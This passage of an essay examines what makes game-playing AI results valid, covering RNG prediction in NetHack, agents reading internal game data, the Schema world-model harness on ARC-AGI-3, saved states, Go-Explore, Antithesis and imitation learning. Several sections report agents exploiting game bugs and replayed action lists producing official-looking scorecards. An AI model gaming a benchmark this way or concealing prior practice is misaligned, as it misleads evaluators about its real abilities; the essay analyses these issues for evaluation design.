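The bot SWAGGINZZZ won NetHack in 2019 in a completely different way. It played a Tourist, one of the weakest heroes, and Ryan and colleagues still list its win as the fastest in real time on NAO, another popular public server.

The bot SWAGGINZZZ predicted the game's dice rolls. The random number generator that produces them also chooses the hero's starting equipment. Its makers used the game's code to prepare a huge table of possible starts, then looked up the equipment they saw on the screen to find out which sequence of numbers the server was using.

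Knowing the next roll doesn't help much if it is a bad one, but SWAGGINZZZ could also skip to a good roll by taking actions that used up random numbers without using game time. Suppose an action succeeds one time in 100 and uses one random number. An ordinary player needs 100 turns on average, and the hero may die in the meantime. A bot that can skip bad numbers without using game time discards 99 on average and then succeeds in one turn.

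Developers soon changed NetHack to stop these manipulations. A rule against reading the game's memory would not have excluded the bot, because it saw the same screen as a human player and sent ordinary key presses. Küttler and colleagues therefore had good reason to forbid manipulation of the random numbers in a separate rule.

SWAGGINZZZ and Astra both used knowledge of NetHack's code, but only Astra had to survive without knowing what would happen next. Astra's win is therefore some evidence of an ability to cope with danger and bad luck. SWAGGINZZZ's win is no evidence of that ability. It is better evidence of the skill of its human makers, who reconstructed a server's random numbers from a bag of food and darts.

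### Data in place of the picture

An agent can benefit from a game's internal state without cheating. Many harnesses send names and numbers from that state to the model instead of a picture, partly because models handle text better. Depending on what the data include, this can be harmless or can reveal much of what the player is meant to discover.

In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra played part of *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game, without seeing any images of it. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model used an open-source program called agent-wow on a private server. It finished the starting zone for orcs in 40 minutes without dying.

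Astra had two inputs. One was the network packets that the server sends to a player's computer. A normal copy of the game turns these packets into a picture, so reading them directly mainly spared Astra from having to interpret images. The other was the game's database files, which include the quests and the positions of characters. The developer compared reading these files to a human player studying Wowhead, a website of *World of Warcraft* guides, for several hours. 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, repeats this comparison but also states that nobody taught Astra to play. That seems too generous, because a new player could learn most of what there is to learn in a starting zone from a file of quests and locations.

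Astra did use the files sensibly. According to 克雷西, it visited a trainer to learn new skills before entering the last cave, and took on two quests there at once to save a trip. The prompt contained neither idea. This is decent evidence that Astra can plan from complete information, but almost no evidence that it can find its way in an unfamiliar world.

The navigation grid, a map of where characters can walk, also contained errors. It marked some places as open where the terrain should have had a wall, and Astra walked through them. The developer counted this as exploiting a bug, though Astra had no image of the game in which to see the wall. An agent that plays from internal data relies on a description of the game that does not always match what people see.

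Astra had less of a spoiler when it played *Portal*, a puzzle game in which the player opens linked holes in walls and floors. Notebookcheck reports that an enthusiast called CozyBlaze gave it the full 3D game without a walkthrough or scripted aid. A modified version of SourcePauseTool, a plugin that speedrunners use, froze the game whenever Astra needed to think. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Autonomously Beats 3D Puzzle Game Portal* adds that Astra analysed screenshots and coordinates during these pauses. The run took 24 hours and cost $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

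Coordinates spare an agent from judging distances by eye, and pausing removes the need for fast reactions, but neither contains the solution to a puzzle. The run therefore provides little evidence about whether Astra could play *Portal* at normal speed from the picture alone, but these inputs only slightly weaken a claim about solving the puzzles. Astra's memory of *Portal* from its training is a bigger concern for that claim than the coordinates are.

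The Minecraft win by four Gemini 4 Argon agents falls between these cases. The agents controlled their players through Mineflayer, which gives a program the surrounding blocks, creatures and items as data. They could also message each other in the game's chat and keep a shared memory. Faldor and colleagues assigned no roles and wrote no game logic, and the agents wrote all 2,783 programs.

Mineflayer also gives agents access to information that the ordinary game hides from players. A Minecraft server normally sends a player's computer whole sections of the world, including ore buried in rock. The game doesn't display the buried ore, but a program can search the data for it. An agent that does this looks up the ore's location instead of exploring to find it, even though it uses only the standard library. Faldor and colleagues name the library in their claim, but a reader who doesn't know what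 it can do might assume it only provides controls.

Even with good data, the agents died 605 times, about once every 2.7 minutes, on the Easy difficulty setting. They reached the dragon's dimension after 13 hours and 33 minutes, then needed almost 14 more hours to destroy its ten healing crystals and kill it. This approach would have failed at once in NetHack, where death is permanent, but Minecraft lets a dead player return and try again. The run cost an estimated $520, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. In an earlier 141-hour test, Astra got further in Minecraft than any other AI system, but it spent several hours farming potatoes after an exploding monster killed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

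| Run | What the agent received | What this replaced | What the agent still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, NetHack | Text terminal, reference material including the source | Discovery of the rules | Explore, identify items, survive the dice |
| Astra, *World of Warcraft* | Network packets, database files, navigation grid; no picture | Seeing, finding quests and characters | Choose an order, fight, manage equipment |
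| Astra, *Portal* | Screenshots, coordinates, pauses | Judging distances, fast reactions | Solve the puzzles |
| Gemini 4 team, Minecraft | Mineflayer's data and controls, chat, shared memory | Seeing, some exploration | Plan, write programs, fight, coordinate |

*Inputs of four runs by language models in 2026.*

### Code that nobody published

A game's maker can keep the source secret, but this protects less than it used to. *From 8086 to AI* (Astbury, 2026) describes rebuilding the 1993 PC version of *Xenon 2*, a spaceship shooting game, without its source. Astbury had only the finished program, 123,496 bytes of machine code, and the graphics and level files. With help from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, Astbury worked out what the machine code did and rebuilt the game in JavaScript, a language that runs in web browsers.

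Astbury then tested AI players in the rebuilt game. Having a complete working copy was not enough by itself to produce a good player. Some models did not steer, and one ship spent several minutes "arguing with a rock", although an AI player eventually defeated a boss.

A player with a copy of the finished program can, with enough effort, recover most of what the source code would have revealed. A game that runs only on the tester's server is safer because the player gets only the screen, but even the screen is enough to reconstruct some games. In *GameReplica* (2026), the agents' task is to write a program that reproduces a web game they see only as pixels.

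In that benchmark, access to the original source would be cheating, because the test is to rebuild that code from the pixels. Agents that play unfamiliar games can use the same ability by writing down the rules as code while they play.

### How Schema works out the rules

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea. Schema is a harness in which a language model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The program is a world model, an agent's own representation of how a game responds to actions. The language model doesn't change during play.

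At the start the agent knows which actions are available but not what they do or how to win. It tries some actions, and Schema records what the screen showed before and after each one. The agent then writes a program P that makes a prediction:

(predicted next screen, new hidden state) = P(old hidden state, current screen, action)

The hidden state covers whatever the agent has to remember because the screen doesn't show it, such as whether it has already used a switch in another room.

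Next, Schema replays the whole history through P and lists every step where the prediction was wrong. If *H* is the history, the list is

M(P, H) = all steps in H where P's prediction differs from what happened

P passes only if the list is empty. This is stricter than checking only the latest surprise, because a change that explains a new event often breaks the explanation of an old one.

In one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, the agent carried an orange key over a certain tile. P predicted that the key would stay orange, but it turned blue. In the replay, P predicted 138 of 139 steps correctly. The agent added a rule for the tile, and the new version got all 139 right.

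Once P passes, the agent can use it as a private copy of the game. The agent specifies a goal, such as finishing the level or reaching a place where it can test a hypothesis, and a search program tries sequences of actions inside P. These actions don't count as moves in the real game. In the level with the key, the search examined 2,496 positions and found a 15-move solution.

Finally, Schema carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first difference, it drops the rest of the plan and returns control to the agent, which revises P or investigates further.

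Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with a minimal harness without tools. They scored much higher with their makers' ordinary coding tools, which let them keep notes and run programs, and came close to the maximum with Schema.

| Model | Ordinary coding tools | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
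| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

*RHAE on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, from Zeng and colleagues.*

Fable 5 finished all 25 games with Schema, using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. With its ordinary tools it finished 14.

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the loop one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

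| Version of Schema | RHAE | Example of the effect in one level |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | 1,219 actions instead of 279 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% | A revision cut agreement with the history from 97.7% to 65.2% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% | 233 actions instead of 65 |
| No checks while carrying out a plan | 52.4% | 42 more actions after the first wrong prediction, until the energy ran out |

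*What happened when Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema.*

The version without search is the most interesting for the debate about source code, because the agent knew the rules well enough and still played badly. By the start of the level that took 233 actions, the agent's program had correctly predicted all 252 steps recorded so far. The agent took so many actions because it worked out its routes by hand.

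Checking predictions during play made the biggest difference. In the level where the agent ran out of energy, it believed it could reuse refuelling stations, but each one worked only once. A single failed prediction would have corrected this belief if the agent had been checking, but it kept following its plan. Without the check, 58% of its actions across the ten games came after a prediction had failed.

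These results come from the public games, whose source code anyone can download. The models' training data ended in January or February 2026, before the games came out in March, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Schema's developers, however, could study the games while designing it. A test on the hidden games would be stronger evidence, but ARC Prize doesn't release those for academic use.

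Results on two other benchmarks make it less likely that the design suits only ARC-AGI-3. One of them, DiG-bench, consists of text games with hidden rules, in which the player has few lives and can lose one by answering wrongly. With GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, Schema won all 21 public games and a basic harness won 19. The gap was larger at medium effort, where Schema won 19 games and lost 34 lives, while the basic harness won 11 and lost 96. Writing and testing programs seems to replace some of the thinking that a model would otherwise have to do.

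MazeBench is a world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to collect. In 36 hours, Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. This is only slightly better than the median of the 50 best human players, who collected 29 gems and visited about 137 rooms, but Astra used fewer than half as many actions. Astra learned early on that players on ice slide until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it met another icy room, added the new layout to its program and found a 38-move route, and every move went as predicted.

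Strong models also do some of this without Schema. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

### Inferred code and supplied code

After a long game, the program Schema writes may closely resemble the game's source code. An agent could use either one to predict the effects of its actions and search for a route. It may therefore seem odd to admire an agent for writing such a program but disqualify it for reading the source code.

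The difference is where the information came from. Schema's agent learned each rule by taking actions in the real game, and RHAE counts those actions. The agent had to decide what to try, notice what was surprising and choose between explanations. An agent given the source code doesn't have to do any of this, so the test can't measure its ability to discover the rules.

Inferred code can also be wrong in ways that supplied code cannot. Suppose an agent has opened a blue door with a blue key and a red door with a red key. "A key opens a door of its own colour" fits these observations, and so does "any key opens any door". The agent needs to try a blue key on a red door to find out which rule is right. An agent with the source code can skip this experiment. It can also read that level 6 has a green door, which an agent that learns from play won't encounter until it gets there.

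The same file can change from one kind of code to the other without any edits. If Schema's agent finishes a game and keeps its program for its own next attempt, it is learning from play, as long as the protocol allows several attempts. The program becomes a spoiler if a developer gives the finished version to a new agent and reports the result as a first attempt.

### Does the source give the game away?

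Knowing NetHack's source code doesn't seem to make the game easy to win, even though players have had decades to study it. Many players have read the code, and most of their characters still die. AutoAscend, a bot built using the source code, never came near the Amulet.

This argument proves only that the source is not enough to win, though players sometimes treat it as proof that the source hardly matters. Nodine needed about 1,700 games to win without spoilers, and Astra needed three with spoilers available. The comparison is unfair in several ways, since Astra is a very different player and had read much of the web. Still, Nodine may well have spent a few hundred of those games learning things that a reader of the source can look up in an afternoon, such as how to avoid starving, choking or turning to stone.

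ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is the clearest case of a benchmark that source code would spoil, because an agent has to "discover what winning looks like", as ARC Prize (2026) put it at launch. An agent with the source code could read the goal and the effect of every key, then search for a short solution to each level before making its first official move. Fable 5 needed only 57% as many actions as humans, even though it had to infer the rules as it played. With the code, it would not need to experiment, and a near-perfect score would show only that it can read a program and search.

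Searching is not always trivial, as the agent with the correct rules and 233 actions shows. A game could have rules so complicated, or levels so large, that even an agent with the full source code would struggle. Designers could make a fair test from such a game, much as General Game Playing does, but it would test planning rather than discovery.

NetHack can also test discovery if the player chooses to treat it that way. Nodine did, and reading the source for a single evening would have ended that attempt, even though the game would have stayed deadly. Astra's win is compatible with the claim that a language model can finish a long and dangerous game when it has access to the rules. A claim that Astra worked out NetHack for itself would need another run, using a model that had never read the rules and could not look them up.

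## Saved states, restarts and repeatable games

An agent can beat some games without knowing the rules or reading the code, by replaying them enough times. How much replaying helps depends on whether the game always responds the same way to the same actions and whether the agent can return to a position it has already reached.

Imagine a game in which the player has to call ten coin tosses in a row, and a wrong call ends the attempt. If the game tosses new coins each time, the player wins on average once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts, and practice doesn't help.

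If the game instead uses the same ten tosses every time, a player who remembers them loses at most ten attempts, one per coin, before winning. From then on, the player can win with a memorised list ("heads, heads, tails" and so on) without looking at the coins. Researchers call this open-loop play, because nothing that happens in the game affects the list. A closed-loop player looks at the screen before choosing each action.

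Saved states make this quicker. Without them, a player needs up to 65 calls, because every new attempt has to repeat the earlier tosses. A player who saves before each toss needs at most 20. With 1,000 tosses, the maximums are 501,500 and 2,000.

Saved states help even more if the game tosses new coins in each attempt. A complete snapshot includes the state of the random number generator, so reloading it produces the same next toss. A player who calls heads and loses can go back and call tails. Ten correct calls in a row, which should happen once in 1,024 attempts, then require at most one reload per toss.

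### Atari games and the Brute

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. Most of its games started in the same state every time, and the same button presses led to the same result.

The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and three others introduced in 2013, lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator, software that imitates the console. Researchers have used it to test both planning and learning. In planning, the program may try some actions, restore the earlier state and try others before it commits to a move. In learning, the program can only play forward and has to improve from its own past games. Planning and learning scores for the same game shouldn't be ranked together, because the planning program can experiment with a perfect copy of the game.

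Some games stay hard even when the player can search a perfect copy of them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player needs hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that UCT, a standard planning method, scored zero there even when it could search inside the emulator, because it never reached any points that could have shown which moves were good.

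Some of the researchers behind the Machado paper built a program called the Brute to find out how far pure memorisation could go. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has experienced from the start of the game in a tree. Because the game is predictable, the Brute needs to try an action only once in a given position to learn its result. It follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better sequence. It doesn't need saved states, because repeating the same button presses from the start always leads to the same position.

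Machado and colleagues let the Brute play five games for 50 million frames each and compared it with DQN, the neural network agent that first reached human level in many Atari games. The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* and did worse in the other three. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. This was a problem for the benchmark, because it meant that an agent could score highly after learning nothing except a route.

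### Sticky actions

To fix this, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the environment. At every step, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one.

Take a memorised list of 100 presses, each different from the one before. The chance that the emulator carries out the whole list unaltered is

0.75^100 ≈ 0.00000000000032

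or about 3 in 10 trillion. On average it replaces 25 of the presses.

A list that mostly holds the same button does better, because repeating "right" after "right" changes nothing. If the 100 steps contain only ten changes of button, the list runs unaltered with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%. An altered run may also succeed anyway, since it often doesn't matter if the hero starts walking a sixtieth of a second late. But an open-loop player can't correct such errors, so they add up. (The chance that the old action continues for exactly *k* extra steps is 0.25^k × 0.75. Machado and colleagues print the two numbers the other way round, which would make three presses in four arrive late.)

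| Game | Brute, predictable | Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

*Average scores with and without sticky actions, from Machado and colleagues.*

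Sticky actions reduced DQN's score by at most 11% and the Brute's by at least 62%, so they distinguish the two kinds of agent well.

Researchers had already tried other remedies. One was to make the agent wait for a random number of steps at the start. This shifts the timing of the hazards, but the rest of the game remains predictable, and in *Freeway* the wait has no effect. Another was to start the agent from random positions in a human player's game. The game is still predictable from there, and scores become hard to compare. For example, an agent that starts halfway through a game of *Pong* cannot score the full 21 points.

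Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones defeats memorisation, but it can ruin good play. In *Q\*bert*, a single wrong jump takes the hero off the edge of a pyramid. Sticky actions are less disruptive because they only continue what the agent was already doing. An agent that lets go of the joystick shortly before the edge will usually stop in time.

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions for both training and the final test, but the most successful use of saved states in Atari games followed only half of this advice.

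### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and three colleagues at Uber AI Labs developed Go-Explore for games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare. They thought earlier agents failed partly because they forgot how to return to promising places or went off course on the way back. Go-Explore therefore keeps a record of these places and returns to them before exploring further.

The first phase is a search:

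1. The program starts an archive that contains only the opening position.
2. It picks a position from the archive, with a preference for those that look promising, such as ones it has rarely visited.
3. It restores the saved state of that position.
4. It takes up to 100 random actions from there, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the hero actually gets somewhere.
5. It adds every new kind of position to the archive, along with the saved state, the score and the list of actions that led there. If it reaches a known position with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry.

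To decide what counts as new, the program shrinks the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 blocks with very few shades. Two screens that look the same at this size belong to the same cell, and the archive keeps one entry per cell.

This phase uses no neural network. In a predictable game, the program could also return to a position by replaying the actions that led to it. However, Ecoffet and colleagues found that restoring states reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold. After 1.2 billion frames, 57 of 100 runs had finished the first level.

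The search produces a list of presses like the Brute's, and sticky actions would ruin it in the same way. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to play well despite disturbances. The network starts near the end of a successful run and practises until it scores at least as well as the run did from there. The training program then moves the starting point back a little and repeats the process until the network can play from the beginning. This phase also depends on saved states, because the network has to start in the middle of the game.

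Training took 4.35 billion frames on average, so making a solution reliable took far more frames than finding it. Training succeeded in only 40% of attempts when it used a single run as the example, but in all five attempts that used ten runs. Ecoffet and colleagues then tested the networks with sticky actions and a random wait at the start.

They also tried a version with domain knowledge. It sorted positions by the hero's coordinates, the room, the level and the rooms where the hero had found the keys it was carrying, rather than by the shrunken image. Hand-written detectors read this information from the screen. The search used it, but the final network still received only the screen image.

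| Version | How it returned to old positions | Domain knowledge | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Restored saved states | No | 43,763 |
| 2019 | Restored saved states | Yes | 666,474 |
| 2020 | Restored saved states | No | 43,791 |
| 2020 | Restored saved states | Yes | 1,731,645 |
| 2020 | Played its way back | Yes | 97,728 |

*Go-Explore's scores in* Montezuma's Revenge*, from both papers by Ecoffet and colleagues. Human experts averaged 34,900.*

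Domain knowledge multiplied the score by about 15 in the first paper and 40 in the second. It is a fairly small game-specific input, since it specifies which differences between positions matter but not where to go. In *Pitfall*, a jungle game with 255 rooms, the 2019 version found no points without domain knowledge and averaged 59,494 with it.

The search also found a little-known bug that it had not been set up to look for. The bug keeps the hero in a room where valuable gems go on appearing, and the highest-scoring route used it in 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the networks.

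### The dispute over resets

Ecoffet and colleagues first announced Go-Explore in a blog post, which started a debate about whether a learning agent may reset the game in this way. The best earlier agents had averaged about 11,500 points, and most of them were trained with randomness throughout. Go-Explore explored only in a predictable game, and randomness was added afterwards. The blog post had also tested the final agents with only a random wait at the start, a method that Machado and colleagues had found too weak. The 2019 paper added sticky actions to the test.

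Ecoffet and colleagues replied by proposing separate benchmarks for problems with and without a usable simulator, and they limited their own claims to problems with one. Engineers usually train robots in a simulator, and how often they reset it doesn't matter if the finished robot works reliably. Without a usable simulator, an agent has to deal with chance from the start.

This is a good answer about what Go-Explore is for, and it is also a concession that the comparison with earlier agents was uneven, since most of them had solved a harder version of the task. The networks' scores are still valid because the networks played under sticky actions and saw only the screen. Showing that Go-Explore explored better than its rivals under equal conditions needed another experiment.

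In *First return, then explore*, the preprint of a 2021 *Nature* article, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) trained a network to travel to a chosen position in Go-Explore's archive along the best known route, so the program no longer restored saved states. It averaged 97,728 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, more than eight times the previous best score under sticky actions. They concluded that Go-Explore's success did not come only from restoring states.

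That conclusion seems right, but saved states still look very valuable. With the same kind of domain knowledge, the version that restored them scored nearly 18 times as much as the version that didn't. The scores exaggerate the gap, though, because all levels after the third are almost identical, and beyond a certain score an agent is mostly repeating the third level. The version without saved states was also still improving when its training ended.

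In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues described a more basic weakness of searching in a predictable game. Suppose an agent has to cross a busy highway. It could take a bridge, which is safe but slow, or run through the traffic. If the cars always come at the same moments, the search will eventually find a gap, and the agent will take the shorter route. But once the traffic varies, no amount of training can make that route safe.

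### Antithesis and NetHack

Antithesis, a software-testing company, applies the same idea to games with a lot of randomness. Human players can spend years on NetHack without winning once. In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that the company's system finds a winning path on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds within five minutes, with a median time of under two minutes on the seeds it solves.

Grieser (2026), a colleague of theirs, explains how the system plays in *My quest to see all of Tetris*. It runs short trials of random inputs from known positions, measures what each trial achieved, and records the interesting positions. It takes snapshots sparingly because it can recreate any other moment by loading the closest earlier snapshot and replaying the inputs from there.

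This works for old Nintendo games because the inputs alone determine what happens. For other programs, Antithesis built a virtual machine that supplies all the randomness and can reproduce it exactly. This makes a game with thousands of dice rolls as repeatable as an Atari game.

The search still needs guidance. Grieser's search was stuck at level 160 of *Tetris* for a while before it got through all the levels. For NetHack, Ryan and colleagues describe a tool that lets people or AI agents specify part of a task and leave the rest to the search. The result therefore also depends on the prior knowledge of NetHack used to specify the task.

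At Antithesis, Grieser writes, "beating" a game normally means finding a set of inputs that plays it to a win. This is what Go-Explore had after its first phase. A NetHack player has to solve a different problem, because death is permanent and nobody knows the next roll:

- Search: for one particular seed, find a list of actions that wins.
- Play: find a way of choosing actions that wins as often as possible on seeds nobody has seen, with one life each.

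In the game with ten new coins, a search with saved states finds a winning list on 100% of seeds, using at most 20 calls per seed. A player with one life wins 0.1% of the time, regardless of skill. Skill matters far more in NetHack than in coin tosses, but the example shows why nobody can convert a search's success on 80% of seeds into a chance of winning with one life.

When a badly wounded hero meets a soldier ant, a fast insect that kills many beginners, a careful player flees, prays or uses up a valuable item. A search can attack instead. If the hero dies, the search goes back, takes a step to the left first to change the random rolls, and keeps trying until the ant misses and the hero hits. The finished path contains only the lucky attempt. This is the highway problem again, except that Antithesis doesn't need a path that works twice under different conditions.

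The path is also useless on another seed and probably fragile even on its own seed. *What is seeding?*, written for the similar dungeon game *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, explains that once two runs use their random numbers differently, they usually diverge quickly and thoroughly. After one extra key press near the start, the rest of the list could include attacks on monsters that are no longer there.

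Searching ahead is different from rewinding and can be part of honest play. Amber Eye, the *Slay the Spire* engine by 8e9f, searches ahead without knowing which card comes next, so its 90% is an ordinary win rate. GPT-6 Astra's one win in three attempts at NetHack is also an ordinary win rate, because it played on a server that it could not rewind. Astra's 33% is better evidence of an ability to survive in NetHack than Antithesis's 80%.

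The Antithesis result is still valid. A software tester looking for a crash needs only one sequence of inputs that causes it and a way to reproduce it exactly, and finding such a sequence in a program as complicated as NetHack is impressive. But Ryan and colleagues go further and present their system as the first that can reliably beat the game, although by the standards of NetHack players it wins by save scumming on an enormous scale.

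### How rules limit restarts today

A protocol can forbid rewinding, as the NetHack Learning Environment's does, or penalise it, as ARC-AGI-3's does. ARC-AGI-3's games are predictable enough that *Memento 3* (2026), which describes an agent for the test, models each level as a rule in which the current state and the action fully determine the next state. A memorised list of actions would therefore work perfectly.

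Some of the games offer an undo action, which is a saved state from one step earlier. An agent can also restart the current level at any time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a restart counts as an action and can't take the agent back to a level it has already completed. The reset that opens a game doesn't count as an action, according to *Tycho* (2026).

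Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent fails after 25, restarts and then finishes in 20. The restart counts as one action, so the agent has used 25 + 1 + 20 = 46 actions and scores (20/46)^2 = 19%. If the failed attempt and the restart had not counted, it would have scored 100%. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the testers also stop an agent once it has used five times the human baseline, when it could earn at most (1/5)^2 = 4% for the level.

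An agent could avoid this penalty by practising the whole game and then starting again with the count reset to zero. ARC Prize prevents this with its competition mode. An agent may open each game only once and have only one scorecard, and a request to restart the whole game restarts only the current level. ARC Prize requires this mode for its Kaggle contest and its leaderboard of unverified results.

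The rules can't cover practice with the public games on people's own computers, though. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an open-source project from the software company Agno in which agents keep notes from earlier plays. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on its first run. In three further runs with its notes, it scored 100% twice and 94.81% once, so replaying the games usually helped but not always. One of the perfect runs took 7,189 actions, compared with 9,422 in the first run.

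After each finished run, the project replays the recorded actions on ARC Prize's server in competition mode and receives an official scorecard. The scorecard correctly shows one play of each game and no forbidden restarts, but it can't show that the agent had played the games before. The Brute relies on the same method, which works in both cases because the games are predictable, so repeating a list of actions produces the same result.

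Bedi discloses that the perfect scores came from repeat runs on public games, so the claim is honest, but someone else could produce the same scorecard without disclosing this. Sticky actions would expose a replayed list of moves, but they would also disrupt a quarter of the moves in a test that counts every move. Hidden games are a better defence for ARC-AGI-3 because nobody can practise on them beforehand.

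## Human replays and demonstrations

The lists of moves in Agno's ARC-AGI-3 project came from the agents' own earlier runs. Developers can also get such lists from human players, who have uploaded millions of recorded games to game servers and video sites. A recording may contain the player's key presses, the screen images, or both. An agent can repeat the recorded moves, learn to imitate the player, or start practicing from points in the recorded game.

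How much a recording gives away depends mainly on what it shows:

- The tested level itself. If the game is predictable, the recording is a finished solution.
- Other parts of the tested game, such as earlier levels or other random dungeons. The key presses are useless in a new layout, but an agent can still learn what the objects do and what good players try to achieve.
- Other games. An agent can learn only general habits from these, such as trying each button once or walking up to anything that stands out.

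### Learning to copy a player

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. Developers split the recordings into pairs, each with a situation *s* and the action *a* that the player chose there. A neural network looks at each situation and gives every possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × [log π(a1 | s1) + log π(a2 | s2) + ... + log π(aN | sN)]

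Here *N* is the number of pairs, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose a starving NetHack hero prayed in the recording. If the network gives praying a probability of 0.9, the loss for this pair is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Training therefore adjusts the network most strongly where it gave the player's action a low probability.

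The formula doesn't take winning into account. It gives a pointless step down a corridor the same weight as the prayer that saved the hero, so the network learns the player's bad habits along with the good ones.

### How small errors grow

Suppose an imitator chooses the wrong action 1% of the time, which sounds excellent. It gets through 1,000 steps without an error with probability

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

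or about once in 23,000 games. On average it makes its first mistake after 99 correct steps.

One mistake by the imitator may do no harm in itself, but it can lead to others. An expert at a racing game stays on the road, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of getting back onto the road from the grass. If the imitator drifts onto the grass, it has almost no training for that situation and is likely to make more mistakes.

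Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a game last *T* steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at every step, and let *J* be the expected total cost. If the imitator disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations that the expert visits, then

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*T* is squared because the imitator could make its first mistake at any of *T* steps, with a chance of at most about ε at each, and that mistake can ruin up to *T* steps. An imitator that always recovered immediately would lose only about *T*ε.

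With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1%, a racing imitator that always recovers loses about 10 steps, while one that stays on the grass after its first error loses about 901. The worst-case bound is 10,000 steps, which is more than the whole game and so too loose to be useful at this error rate. At an error rate of 0.01%, the bound is 100 steps. Imitators do much better than the bound in games where they can recover from mistakes.

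Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The imitator plays, the expert gives the right action for each situation the imitator reached, and those answers go into the training data. If the expert can recover from the imitator's mistakes, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's then grows roughly in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

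This needs an expert who can answer thousands of questions, so existing recordings aren't enough. Most successful systems have instead started with imitation and then let the agent improve by playing. This makes it hard to tell how much of the final result came from people, unless somebody trains the same agent without the recordings.

### Go and StarCraft

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned by imitating human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong players on a public server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. The network then trained by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the result beat the version trained only on human games in more than 80% of games.

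A year later, AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

That famous number doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because the two programs also had different networks and search methods. Another experiment in the same paper does isolate it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to imitate human games. This network started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

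In Go, less than a day of training on DeepMind's hardware could replace the human games, though this took AlphaGo Zero about 30 times as many games as the human collection contained. Go is also unusually easy to start learning through random play. Every game has a winner, so even two very weak players get some information about which moves were less bad.

In *StarCraft II*, a real-time war game, a player has to gather resources, build factories and train an army for minutes before seeing any benefit, and random clicking almost never gets that far. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained DeepMind's AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. After long practice against other versions of itself, it ranked above 99.8% of ranked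 players.

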